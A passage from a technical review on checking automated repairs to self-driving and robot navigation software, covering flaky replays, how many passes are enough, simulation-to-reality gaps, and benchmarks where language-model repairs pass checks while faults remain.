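A revision can pass its replay without repairing anything, because the old program sometimes passes too. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 658 simulated scenarios in which Apollo had crashed and reran each one nine times with the same version of Apollo. Each round reproduced 564 to 598 of the crashes (86% to 91%), and only 471 (72%) happened in every rerun. A repair loop that replayed each scenario once with a revision that did nothing would have counted 9% to 14% of them as repaired.

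A run's record enters the repair loop because the run failed. A scenario that fails one time in five will eventually produce such a record, but its next run will probably pass even if the engineer's change has no effect.

A passing replay supports the conclusion that the revised program handles the replayed scenario. More passes in the same scenario add support for that conclusion, but they don't support the conclusion that the program handles similar scenarios in the simulator or that the real vehicle is fixed.

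### What a replay has to reproduce

The revised program has to face the situation in which the old one failed. That situation has several parts:

- The start state includes the program's internal state, such as whether the planner has already decided to overtake, as well as the scenario's starting conditions.
- The other road users have to move as they did before, and react plausibly if the repaired car does something new.
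- Each module has to receive its data at realistic moments, because a late forecast can change the plan.
- The sensor input has to match what the cameras and laser scanners would pick up from wherever the repaired car goes.

Playing back the recorded data reproduces what the program received, but the car's decisions during playback don't affect what happens next. Huai and colleagues use this method to test Apollo's planner, which always gives the same output for the same input. Their tool works out which messages the planner was using each time it made a plan, then feeds it those messages again. The tool reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 plans exactly, whereas rerunning the whole scenario reproduced 1,116 on average.

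A replay test shows whether the repaired planner still makes the bad decision. The planner passes if it no longer produces a path close to the faulty one, so a new path that hits a different vehicle would also pass. Once the planner decides differently, the log no longer matches the drive, so the test is a useful early check but cannot show how the new drive would end.

Closed-loop simulation can show the effects of a car's commands, because those commands determine where the simulated car goes and what it senses next. It is also a harder test. In *RealEngine* (2025), driving models scored lower in closed-loop simulation than when they planned the whole path at once.

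### Road users that follow the log

When the record comes from a real road, the simplest way to simulate the other road users is to make them repeat their recorded movements. This works only while the repaired car stays close to its own recorded movements. Suppose it brakes two seconds earlier than it did in the record. In the replay, the van behind doesn't react and hits the car, whereas a real driver would have slowed down and avoided the collision.

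Logged traffic can also make a repair look better than it is. For example, an oncoming driver in the record may have braked hard because the car turned in front of them. In the replay, that driver brakes again even if the repaired car waits, so the car gets a gap that it would not get in real traffic.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, measured the problem in 2,636 eight-second situations built from real driving data. In each one, a car takes a feasible path that differs from the recorded one, for example by changing lane, turning elsewhere or driving more slowly. When the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements, the car collided with at least one of them in 83% of the situations. The researchers chose situations in which the new path would create a conflict, so the rate for an ordinary repair should be lower.

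When learned models that react to the car replaced the logged traffic, collisions in which the other vehicle was at fault fell from 0.98 per situation to about 0.14 with the best models. That is still about one collision for every seven situations. Three of these models caused only about 0.01 collisions per situation when they controlled every vehicle, including the car under test. Traffic models that look realistic on their own can therefore respond badly to a car that does something unexpected.

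Many simulators use rule-based drivers, which adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces them with learned drivers and reports more realistic interactions. Any reactive traffic can still hide unsafe driving, because a repaired car that cuts in front of the simulated drivers will pass if they always brake in time.

Sensor input raises a similar difficulty. Once the car leaves its recorded path, the simulator has to draw the other vehicles from angles the original cameras never captured. *RECAST* (2026) describes tests in which one camera-based planner got different results depending on how the simulator drew the other vehicle. A crash in such a replay may therefore be caused by inaccurate rendering rather than a bad plan.

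### Why the same scenario can end differently

Apollo's modules run side by side, each at its own pace, and exchange messages. When the planner starts a new plan, it uses the latest message it has received from each module. If a forecast arrives a few milliseconds later than in the previous run, the planner uses an older one and may choose a slightly different path. The car is then in a slightly different place, which changes what it senses afterwards.

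In one of Huai and colleagues' scenarios, Apollo drives around a stationary vehicle towards a car waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs, it stops well behind the waiting car. In the other four, it pulls up alongside, turns left from a lane meant for going straight, and hits the car.

Simulators add variation of their own. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 short scenarios ten times each in CARLA with the driving system TransFuser++. They call a scenario flaky if the number of violations of any rule differs between runs, and 96 of the 220 (43.6%) were flaky. A scenario in which the car has one collision in one run and two in the next also counts as flaky, so fewer than 96 scenarios may have switched between pass and fail.

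In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the runs differed within the first three sensor observations, which suggests that the variation mostly comes from how CARLA sets up the scenario. The results varied most for two rules, "no collisions with other vehicles" and "no driving much slower than the surrounding traffic". Some of the variation in the collision results may come from a known fault in how this version of CARLA detects collisions.

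In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The researchers also used a different driving system and simpler traffic, so the simulator may not be the only reason for the lower rate. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found that the rate also varied with the setup, from 4% to 68% of tests by one definition of flakiness and up to 74% by another.

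The behaviour program can also be random by design. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies an elevator controller that assigns elevators by randomised search, so its decisions vary even in a deterministic simulator. It also studies a small rover whose runs vary because of its simulator, image processing and message delays.

Valle and colleagues shortened failing scenarios, for example by starting the rover closer to the point where it leaves the track. They ran each shortened version 30 times and kept it only if the same failure occurred about as often as before or more often. The versions they ended up with often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, which makes it easier to tell whether a repair has helped. But a scenario shortened for a repair loop must keep the moments when a better program could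 still avoid the failure. In the earlier example of a car that needs 40 metres to stop, every revision that relies on braking would fail a replay that starts 30 metres from the lorry.

### How many passes are enough?

An engineer needs to know how often the old program fails before interpreting the new program's passes. If the old program fails in 80% of runs, it passes twice in a row only 4% of the time, so two passes by the new program are fair evidence that the revision had some effect. In the red-light scenario, Apollo crashes in about 20% of runs, so equally strong evidence would take 14 passes in a row (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04).

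Many more runs are needed to show that failures have become rare. Let p be the chance that the revised program fails in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with n passes, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance equals 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Passes in a row, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
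|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

FixDrive's 20 repetitions per scenario are thus consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%, even though the car passed every one. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 consecutive passes. A full simulation in Huai and colleagues' experiments took between 35 and 138 seconds on average, depending on which tool had generated the scenario. At 90 seconds each, 299 runs would take one simulator about seven and a half hours.

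Tuzikov (2026), in *RoboBugBench*, grades each repair to robot navigation software on three runs. Tuzikov notes that requiring all three to pass rejects some correct repairs, because the robot's behaviour varies from run to run.

The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of failing and that no run influences another. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) warns that tests break this assumption when one run leaves something behind that affects the next, and recommends starting every run from exactly the same state. The computer's load also matters. If all 20 runs take place on a lightly loaded machine, messages arrive promptly every time, and the bound is weak evidence about a car whose processor is busy.

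The *ADReFT* experiments use a driving system with a synchronised mode, which makes it easier to compare runs before and after a repair. But if a replay is fully deterministic, every run is identical, so twenty passes provide no more evidence than one. They show only that the repair works with one particular timing, and the real car will meet many others. To learn more, the engineer has to vary the timing or the starting conditions.

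### Choosing among many candidates

The bound also assumes that the engineer chose which program to test before seeing any results, but repair loops usually test many candidates and keep one that passed.

Suppose a candidate still fails in 20% of runs. Its chance of passing twenty in a row is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%.

An engineer who tests one such candidate will rarely be misled. But if a language model writes twenty candidates that are all equally poor, and their runs are independent, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is

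1 − (1 − 0.012)²⁰ ≈ 0.21, or 21%.

The engineer would then keep a program that passed twenty replays but crashes one time in five. Testing more candidates makes this more likely, and with 100 the chance is about 69%.

The remedy is to run the chosen program again and judge it only by the new runs. A program that fails 20% of the time has about a 99% chance of failing at least once in twenty fresh runs. If the chosen program fails and the engineer picks another candidate, that candidate needs its own fresh runs. After several such rounds, the final runs have also become part of the selection, so the engineer should set a stricter standard in advance.

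Without fresh runs, the engineer can still state a weaker bound that allows for the selection. To be 95% confident about all twenty candidates at once, each bound has to hold with 99.75% confidence, because the twenty chances of error have to add up to no more than 5%. For a program with twenty passes this gives

1 − 0.0025^(1/20) ≈ 0.26,

so the failure rate could be as high as 26% instead of 14%. Fresh runs are usually the better use of simulator time, since only one program needs them.

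### From one scenario to similar ones

Even 299 fresh passes cover only one scenario. If the oncoming van always starts 60 metres away at 40 km/h, the passes don't show what happens when it starts at 50 metres or travels at 45 km/h.

The same formula can cover a range of scenarios if the engineer draws each run at random from that range. For example, the van's starting distance could vary between 40 and 80 metres and its speed between 30 and 50 km/h. If 299 random variants all pass, the failure rate across the range is below 1% at 95% confidence. This result depends on the chosen range and how likely each value is within it. Because 299 random draws would probably miss a dangerous combination that makes up 0.1% of the range, a falsifier is a useful addition.

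A replay may pass only because of a quirk in the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reduces this risk by running each test in several simulators and treating a result as more reliable when they agree. This helps less when the simulators all simplify the same thing, such as glare on a wet road.

### From the simulator to a real vehicle

A simulator can miss failures that a real car would have, or produce failures that would not happen on the road. In the second case, a repair loop may correct a fault that exists only in simulation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 report measurements for more than one of four aspects (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics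 and safety outcomes). Most therefore cannot show, for example, whether more realistic camera images also lead to more accurate verdicts about crashes.

How much a passing replay shows depends on the fault. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, reports engineers saying that a simulator may be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. A passing replay in a simulator is therefore better evidence that a right-of-way rule has been fixed than that a pedestrian detector has.

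A direct comparison comes from Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They built a small car with a camera and a depth sensor, along with a simulated copy of the car and its indoor tracks. The car had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles, using either a modular driving system or a single neural network. The researchers ran matching scenarios in four ways:

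| Type of test | Car's motion | Sensor input |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual obstacles added |
| Physical test | Real | Real |

Full simulation understated how much the car's behaviour varies in reality. Putting the real car in the loop made its motion more realistic, but not its sensor data. Of the three substitutes for physical tests, mixed reality came closest to the physical results and was the only one to reproduce the real failures. Differences in what the car sensed affected its behaviour more than differences in how it moved.

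That ranking may not hold for a full-size car at motorway speed, where tyre grip and braking distance matter far more than on an indoor track. The experiment suggests that it is sensible to test a repair in mixed reality after the simulator and before the road, especially when the fault involves the sensors.

Where it is safe, the strongest check is to run both programs on a test track. If the old program fails there and the revised one passes repeatedly, the repair works on a physical vehicle in that situation. If the old program also passes, the simulator may have caused the original failure, and the revised program's passes do not show whether the repair worked. These tests cannot establish overall safety, because showing that a self-driving car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, and engineers may need new evidence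 after a software change.

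## Can a repair pass every check and leave the fault in place?

It can, even when the checks are repeated on fresh runs. Those runs show how reliably the repaired program passes, but a check that cannot detect a fault will miss it every time. The record may lack the information needed to reveal the fault, or the fault may do no visible harm until something else goes wrong. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure these cases in robot navigation software.

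### Faulty patches before 2026

Researchers first documented the problem in ordinary software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the published patches of three repair tools, including GenProg, which grew out of Weimer and colleagues' work. Most of the patches produced wrong outputs on the tests used to accept them, but passed because the test scripts contained errors. According to Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, some scripts checked only for a weak sign of correct output. The setup for the programming language PHP used the patched interpreter to help evaluate its own tests.

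The overwhelming majority of the patches were wrong, and each wrong patch amounted to deleting some functionality. Qi and colleagues then built a tool that can only delete functionality, and it found at least as many correct patches as the three earlier tools.

People also write patches that pass their tests and fail in use. *PatchVerif* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) reports 345 patches in the development histories of two autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, that the developers later described as faulty. One of them corrected a bug that made a rover speed up regardless of the pilot's input. The patch made the rover hold a constant speed, so it no longer slowed down for corners. ArduPilot's tests used the default speed, which is low enough for the rover to stay on its path without slowing down. At higher speeds the rover left its path, and the developers noticed only after about three months.

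PatchVerif looks for such patches by running the old and the patched program through the same simulated missions. It varies the commands, settings and surroundings to make the two versions behave as differently as possible. A trained classifier then uses the differences in mission time, battery use, position error and stability to predict whether there is a bug. PatchVerif also checks for unexpected state changes, such as a sensor failure.

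PatchVerif flagged 117 of 1,000 recent patches. Two of these were correct, and the other 115 had introduced previously unknown bugs, of which the developers acknowledged 103. Kim and colleagues read the patches and found six more faulty ones that the tool had missed. These six affected functions such as the display and the flight log, which do not change how the vehicle moves.

Comparing two versions shows what a patch changed, but it doesn't reveal an old fault that the patch left in place, because both versions contain it. This may be one reason why only 3 of the 115 patches were incomplete repairs. Of the rest, 62 fixed one bug but broke something else, and 50 came with new features.

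### RoboBugBench: a repair has to drive the robot

RoboBugBench, the benchmark used in the previous section's example of three-run grading, contains 33 real defects in Nav2, a robot navigation system. Nav2 runs on ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software. Robot software rarely comes with tests of how the robot should behave. Tuzikov cites an earlier collection of ROS defects in which only 15 of 156 runtime bugs had a test that exercised them. RoboBugBench therefore compiles each patch into Nav2 and drives the robot through a simulated room.

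Each defect has two missions. One triggers the fault, and the other, the control mission, uses the same code in a legitimate way. The grader applies two kinds of criteria:

- Criteria for the fault are ones that the faulty program fails and a correct repair must meet. For example, the robot has to reach its goal, or the software has to keep running.
- Criteria for surviving behaviour are ones that the faulty program already meets and a repair must not break. They are necessary because a robot that stands still never collides with anything.

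A typical defect has five of each. The language model receives the source files that the correct repair would change and a one-line summary of the failure, such as "the software crashed and the robot stopped 2.87 metres from its goal". It gets no bug report and cannot run anything. It answers once, with a patch. The median correct repair changes 15 lines.

Claude Sonnet 5 repaired 8 of the 33 defects (24.2%), Claude Opus 5 repaired 10 (30.3%) and Claude Fable 5 repaired 12 (36.4%). Between them, the models repaired 14 different defects. The differences in their repair rates could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the failed patches compiled and ran, but the robot still failed its mission. No patch that fixed its fault broke a behaviour that the criteria protected.

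The models succeeded in 12 of 18 attempts on the six defects judged mainly by whether the software keeps running, compared with 18 of 81 on the defects judged by how the robot drives. Crashes may be easier to repair, but the criterion is also easier to satisfy, since any patch that prevents the crash will meet it. Re-grading the other defects by that criterion alone would help to separate these explanations, but Tuzikov has not done this.

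### Eleven false repairs that passed

Tuzikov wrote false repairs for 11 of the defects to find out which would pass the criteria. Each prevented the observed failure without correcting the fault. Some made the program ignore every change to a setting, some rejected legal values along with the dangerous one, and some handled only the exact value that had triggered the failure.

All 11 false repairs passed, meeting all 162 criterion checks. Tuzikov confirmed that the compiled programs contained the false repairs and that the unrepaired programs failed. Five correct repairs, written differently from the reference repairs, also passed. Those five passes don't show that the grader can tell correct repairs from false ones, since a grader that accepts everything would pass them too.

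Part of the problem was that the grader compared each run separately with a range of values taken from runs of the correct program. Suppose the correct program takes between 20 and 30 seconds to reach the goal, usually about 24. A false repair that takes 29 seconds every time would stay within the range on each run, although its times taken together look quite different from the correct program's.

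Tuzikov therefore rescored the same runs with a rule that compares whole distributions. For each measurement, the Mann–Whitney test ranks the runs of both programs together and calculates the probability that chance alone would separate the two groups this clearly if the programs behaved alike. The rule rejects the repair if this probability is below a threshold α, after a correction for the number of measurements.

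| Rule | False repairs rejected | Correct repairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Each run within the expected range | 0 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Compare distributions, α = 0.001 | 1 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Compare distributions, α = 0.01 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Compare distributions, α = 0.05 | 7 of 11 | 1 of 5 |

At α = 0.01 the new rule catches four false repairs and rejects none of the five correct ones. Five is a small sample, though, and the rule could still reject up to 45% of correct repairs in general, by the same calculation as for passing replays. Tuzikov also compared the thresholds on the same 16 patches, so the best threshold may do less well on new patches.

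The rule also needs many runs of a correct program. If each program has only three runs, chance separates them completely 2 times in 20, so the test cannot reach α = 0.05. RoboBugBench stores about 26 valid runs of the correct program per defect. When three runs are compared with those 26, the probability of complete separation by chance is about 1 in 1,800, which is small enough to allow for the correction.

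A repair can differ from the reference and still be correct. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches to ordinary software, 45 of which differed in code from the developers' version. A correct repair could likewise make a robot take a slightly wider path. With enough runs, a comparison of distributions would detect this harmless difference and reject the repair.

In an actual repair loop, nobody has a correct program to compare with. An engineer can still compare the repaired program with the old one on missions that the old one handled well, as PatchVerif does. The comparison helps protect existing behaviour but cannot show that the fault is gone.

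### What the record leaves out

Some false repairs escaped even the loosest setting. Tuzikov explains them with an argument about what any check can observe. Let σ stand for everything that happens in the robot and its software during a run, and π(σ) for the part that reaches the check. Whatever the check does, its verdict is some function r of π(σ). If two programs produce the same observations, then

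π(σ₁) = π(σ₂), and therefore r(π(σ₁)) = r(π(σ₂)).

Two programs that produce the same record either both pass a check of that record or both fail it. If runs vary by chance and both programs produce each possible record with the same probability, they also pass any such check with the same probability. Robustness has the same limit, because it is also calculated from the record.

One of the false repairs leaves a division by zero in Nav2. Nav2 estimates the robot's position by keeping many guesses and regularly discarding the poor ones. The program divides by a setting that determines how many updates pass between these clean-ups, so the error occurs if somebody changes the setting to 0 while the robot is running. The correct repair replaces the 0 with a permitted value. The false repair checks the new value, prints a warning and reports success, but it stores the value in a variable that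 nothing reads.

On the mission that triggers the fault, both programs end up in exactly the same state. On the control mission, somebody changes the setting to a legal value and the false repair ignores the change. It then cleans up its guesses at the wrong intervals, but the robot drives the same way, so the measurements do not reveal the error.

More runs of the same missions cannot help in such a case. Tuzikov concludes that more missions cannot help either, but a different mission might if it makes the setting affect the observations, for instance by sending the robot down a long corridor where its position is hard to estimate. Tuzikov's conclusion holds only when the observations match in every mission the engineer could run.

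One statistical test in the audit did not separate the surviving false repairs with the available runs. Another test or more data might reveal a difference, so the audit does not prove that all of these repairs are at this limit.

Recording more is a more reliable remedy. In the position example, the program could report which value it is actually using, and a single comparison would expose the false repair. Ordinary log messages are a poor substitute. A simple comparison of logs seemed to flag six of the 11 false repairs, but mostly because Tuzikov had worded their warnings differently from those in the correct programs, so it would miss a false repair with the same wording. Only the two false repairs that rejected legal settings left real evidence in the logs.

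A change to RoboBugBench also caused an extreme case of missing information by cutting the connection that carried the robot's measurements. For about a day, every run recorded only zeros while the robot drove normally. Two checks of the benchmark's own equipment still passed because neither read those measurements. RoboBugBench now confirms that the measurements vary before using them.

Some of the accepted patches behind the 24% to 36% repair rates may be false repairs. The audit does not show how many, because Tuzikov knew the defects and the criteria when writing its false repairs, whereas the models had to work from the code and a one-line summary. The three-run rule would also reject some correct repairs. A correct repair that passes 90% of single runs would fail the rule about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27).

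### RoboDx: counting the faults that remain

Engineers repairing a real defect know about the reported fault, but not about others in the same program. In *ROBODX*, Dan (2026) adds known faults to correct navigation software, so engineers can count the faults that remain after a repair.

The robot has two driven wheels and follows a route of waypoints in simulation. A generator makes one or two small edits to its software, from a library of 143 kinds. The coding agent receives the faulty code, a description of what the robot should do and a report of the symptoms. It can search and edit the files, run tests and simulate four example missions. RoboDx counts the repair as verified if it passes three hidden checks:

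- The code passes its unit tests, some of which the agent has not seen.
- The robot drives 21 unseen scenarios correctly.
- When the whole world is shifted and rotated, the robot's path shifts and rotates with it, to within 2 centimetres.

Driving tests matter here. On 35 of the 94 tasks in the main analysis, the unrepaired program already passed all the unit tests.

In one task, the generator reduced the heading gain, which controls how hard the robot steers back towards its route, from 2.0 to 0.2. It also deleted a cap on the speed command. The code normally caps the requested speed at 0.6 metres per second, then reduces it while the robot points away from its target.

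To illustrate the effect of the missing cap, suppose the next waypoint is so far away that the code requests 5 metres per second, and that it must reduce the speed to 20% because of the robot's direction. With the cap, the command is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 metres per second, so the robot almost stops while it turns. Without it, the command is 5 × 0.2 = 1 metre per second. A later line limits this to 0.6, so the robot never exceeds its rated speed, but it takes the turn at full speed.

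| Faults in the program | Hidden scenarios failed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Missing speed cap only | 0 |
| Low heading gain only | 6 |
| Both | 16 |

With the correct gain, the robot turns so quickly that the missing cap causes no failure. Dan calls this a quiet fault, meaning one that causes failures in the hidden scenarios only when the other fault is also present. Claude Opus 5.5 restored the gain and left the cap out, and its repair passed every check.

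The same thing happened on many tasks. The main set has 100 tasks, and Dan analysed in detail 50 of those with two faults.

| Model | Verified, all 100 tasks | Verified, 50 two-fault tasks | Verified repairs that removed both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71 | 27 | 9 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98 | 48 | 26 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 43 | 23 of 43 |
| GPT 6.1 | 97 | 49 | 25 of 49 |
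| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 49 | 17 of 49 |

The verified rate is therefore 98% even though 32 of Opus's repairs still contain one injected fault each. All 32 faults were quiet.

### How serious are the leftovers?

Of the 32 faults that Opus left in place, 18 were altered constants whose correct values the documentation did not give. One controls how often the software processes messages, and another controls how strongly the compass corrects the robot's estimate of its direction. An agent that reads only the altered value has little reason to think it is wrong. On tasks where the documentation determined the correct code for every quiet fault, Opus removed both faults in 14 of 19 verified repairs.

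However, across ten runs with different models and tools, the agents left the speed cap out of all 38 verified repairs of tasks that included it, even though the documentation states the rated speed. They did so possibly because the later limit already keeps the robot within that speed.

The prompt may also have discouraged agents from looking further, since it told them to "prefer minimal, root-cause fixes". When Dan removed that sentence, Opus removed both faults in 24 of 50 verified repairs, up from 17 of 49. But on tasks Opus had also verified with the original prompt, all six of the repairs it gained came from changing one constant, the weight given to the gyroscope, to a value other than the original. These count as removals because Dan considers a fault removed once the altered text is gone, even if the replacement differs from the correct program. The number of repairs that restored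 the original code in both places stayed at 14.

The same counting rule affects the comparison between models. GPT 6.1 and Sonnet seem more thorough than Opus, but they often changed a gyroscope weight to a value other than the original. They restored the original code in both places in only 11 and 10 repairs, respectively.

To test whether the limited set of tools caused the missed faults, Dan also gave Opus a full command line on 20 of the two-fault tasks. All 20 repairs passed, and 8 removed both faults, compared with 6 under the original setup. In the other 12, the faulty line had appeared on the agent's screen, but none of its later commands referred to it.

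These results do not estimate how often ordinary repairs leave a fault behind. Dan selected two-fault tasks in which most failing scenarios require both faults, and wrote some of the edits after watching agents leave one of two faults in place on earlier tasks. The benchmark shows that strong agents miss such faults when they exist, but not how common these faults are in real robots.

A fault that the checks miss can still cause failures later. The speed cap protects a robot that turns slowly, and causes other than a wrong gain could slow its turns. Engineers could look for such weaknesses by adding a second fault after the repair. If they lowered the heading gain again, the program without the cap would fail 16 scenarios instead of 6. They would need to know roughly how many failures to expect, for example from an earlier release, and would have to guess which second fault to add.

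The missing cap is a different problem from RoboBugBench's observability limit. RoboDx's simulator records the robot's true motion, so the record may well contain a difference, but any difference was too small to fail a scenario. Another gap in RoboDx's checks was easier to close. Two deliberately wrong edits made the robot spin in place at the goal instead of stopping. They passed because the check for stopping used only forward speed. The record already contained the rotation, so a check that also used rotation would have caught the error.

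### Can the agent name the cause?

A passing repair does not show that the agent understood the failure. RoboDx tests that understanding separately by hiding the code and asking the agent to choose the cause from a list. In the speed-cap task, the list had 12 entries, including each fault alone, several pairs of faults, and problems with the robot itself, such as undersized wheels. The agent had 12 points to use on measurements. A status report used 1 point, a test mission 2 and a drive on a test bench 3.

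Opus spent 2 points on a mission along a long straight and saw a top speed of 0.6 metres per second, which it took as evidence that the speed cap was present. But the later speed limit produces the same top speed with or without the cap, so the measurement could not show whether the cap was missing. Opus blamed only the low heading gain, which was half of the fault.

Overall, Opus named the cause in 32 of 44 single-fault tasks and both causes in 10 of 50 two-fault tasks. Its choice of measurements accounted for few of its errors, since in 46 of its 52 wrong answers it had already taken enough measurements to identify the right entry on the list. A simple program that chose measurements at random, but had access to what the simulator would produce for every entry, got 47 of the 50 two-fault tasks right.

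Dan then gave four models the same measurements for each of 94 tasks and varied what else they received.

| Model | Measurements only | With the model's own predictions for each cause | With the simulator's output for each cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27 | 30 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 28 | 93 |
| GPT 6.1 | 36 | 39 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 40 | 94 |

The large gain in the last column needs careful interpretation, because models that have the simulator's output for every cause only need to find the entry that matches the measurements. A plain text comparison does this correctly on all 94 tasks. The experiment suggests that the models' main difficulty is predicting how a given fault would affect the robot. Only 14% to 18% of their predictions matched the simulator to within 10%, which explains why those predictions helped so little.

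The low scores on two-fault tasks may also reflect a tendency in some models to name a single cause. Nothing in the prompt indicated that two faults could be present, and an answer was counted as wrong if it left out a fault that was harmless on its own.

The practical lesson for a repair loop is to simulate each suspected cause instead of asking the model to predict its effects. When Opus could request such simulations while choosing its own measurements, it named the cause on all 94 tasks. This is the counterfactual approach from the section on finding causes, but under ideal conditions that a physical robot would not guarantee. The list of suspected causes always contained the true one, and the "real" robot was itself a simulation, so its measurements matched the predictions exactly.

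### Why the two success rates are not comparable

RoboBugBench and RoboDx differ in nearly every respect that affects the result, so scores of 36% on the first and 98% on the second do not show that robot repair improved almost threefold.

| | RoboBugBench | RoboDx, main set |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 33 real defects in Nav2 | 100 tasks with one or two injected faults |
| Information | The files to change and a one-line failure summary | The faulty code, its documentation and a symptom report |
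| Tools | None | File search and editing, tests, four example missions |
| Attempts | One answer | One submission after up to 25 rounds of work |
| Best result | Claude Fable 5, 12 of 33 | Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 98 of 100 |
| Simulation | Varies between runs, and all three runs must pass | Deterministic, with 21 hidden scenarios |

The tools alone could make a large difference. An agent on RoboDx can test a repair and, if the robot still fails, try another before submitting, whereas a model on RoboBugBench gets no feedback on its patch.

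RoboDx also includes a separate set of 97 real bugs, which gives some idea of how much the type of defect matters. Thirty of them come from Nav2, and Opus 5.5 repaired 27 of those, so a current agent with tools can sometimes repair real defects in this software. But RoboDx grades these repairs with the unit tests that the developers wrote for their own fixes, not by driving the robot. Running the same agent with the same tools on RoboBugBench's 33 defects would show how much of the gap comes from the stricter check.

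## Does the repair hold in other situations, and what does it damage?

A repair that removes the fault behind one recorded failure may not prevent similar failures in other situations, and it may break something that used to work. To measure both effects, engineers need to test the repaired program on scenarios where the old program failed and on scenarios where it succeeded. They then count how many of the earlier failures the repair prevents and how many of the earlier successes become failures.

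Neither set should include scenarios that the repair tool used in its search, because the tool will already have rejected any revision that fails in them. In the extreme case, a revision could make the vehicle brake exactly 12.4 seconds into every drive, which might prevent the recorded crash but no others.

### Overriding a driving system when a collision is near

*ADReFT* reports both measurements for a model that corrects a car's decisions during the drive. At each time step, the model receives the positions, directions and sizes of the surrounding road users, along with the car's planned path. It scores the danger of the car's current command and picks one of ten throttle or brake levels. This level replaces the car's command only if the danger score is above a threshold and the new level is more cautious. The model can therefore slow the car but not steer it.

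Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from test drives to brake as hard as possible whenever another object is within 1 metre, and during the last 3 seconds before a collision. In the second, it replays scenarios and, by trial and error, learns when milder braking is enough. It loses 10 points for a violation and earns more for staying close to the car's own command, especially when the danger score is low.

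The researchers tested the model in the CARLA simulator on Roach, a driving system built as a single neural network, and Pylot, which has separate modules. For each system they collected 40 collisions and 40 successful drives in each of five situations, such as left turns and merging onto a motorway, for a total of 800 cases across both systems.

| Method | Roach: collisions prevented | Roach: successes broken | Pylot: collisions prevented | Pylot: successes broken |
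|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random throttle or brake commands | 27.0% | 6.5% | 16.5% | 2.5% |
| Rule based on time to collision | 58.0% | 3.0% | 42.0% | 1.5% |
| ADReFT, first training stage only | 87.5% | 12.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| ADReFT, both stages | 90.5% | 5.5% | 78.5% | 2.5% |

The paper's summary gives the share of collisions repaired as 85% for Roach and 76% for Pylot, but these figures are the share of collisions prevented minus the share of successes broken.

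The random commands used no information about the danger, yet they prevented more than a quarter of Roach's collisions. Many of these collisions therefore depended on details that almost any change would alter.

Subtracting one percentage from the other is fair only if collisions and successes are equally common, as they are in this test set. Suppose Roach crashed in 1% of drives. At the measured rates, ADReFT would prevent about 90 collisions in 10,000 drives and break about 545 successful ones. It would do more good than harm only if Roach crashed in more than 5.7% of drives, or Pylot in more than 3.1%. The damage on ordinary roads is probably much lower, because the successful test drives came from tools that search for dangerous situations, and the model is less likely to step in on a quiet drive. A test on ordinary drives, such as FixDrive's 269 official scenarios, would measure that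 damage.

The repair did the most damage on left turns, where it caused 5 of Roach's 40 successful drives to fail. This may be because a car that brakes halfway through a turn spends longer in the path of oncoming traffic.

The researchers also ran three testing tools that searched for new violations in the same five situations. The original systems kept accumulating violations as the search went on, while the count with ADReFT stayed lower and stable. The search gives better evidence than the fixed test set does that the repair works in similar scenarios, because the tools were looking for failures of the repaired system.

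In all of these tests, the simulator gave both the driving systems and ADReFT the exact position of every road user. If a real car's cameras missed a pedestrian, that pedestrian would also be missing from ADReFT's input, so the danger score might stay low.

### Protecting what already works

ADReFT's training discourages unnecessary intervention, but nothing in it forbids breaking a success. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, add such a ban. The same five researchers developed the table-based repair of the mountain car. Here they change the weights of the neural network itself and consider many starting states instead of one:

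1. They divide the starting states into small regions. A verifier tries to prove that the controller succeeds from everywhere in each region, and a simulator runs 100 random starting states per region.
2. Regions with a proof become protected, and regions with a failed run are due for repair. Regions with neither are left out of both groups.
3. The algorithm takes the failing region that is closest to success and tries random changes to the weights.
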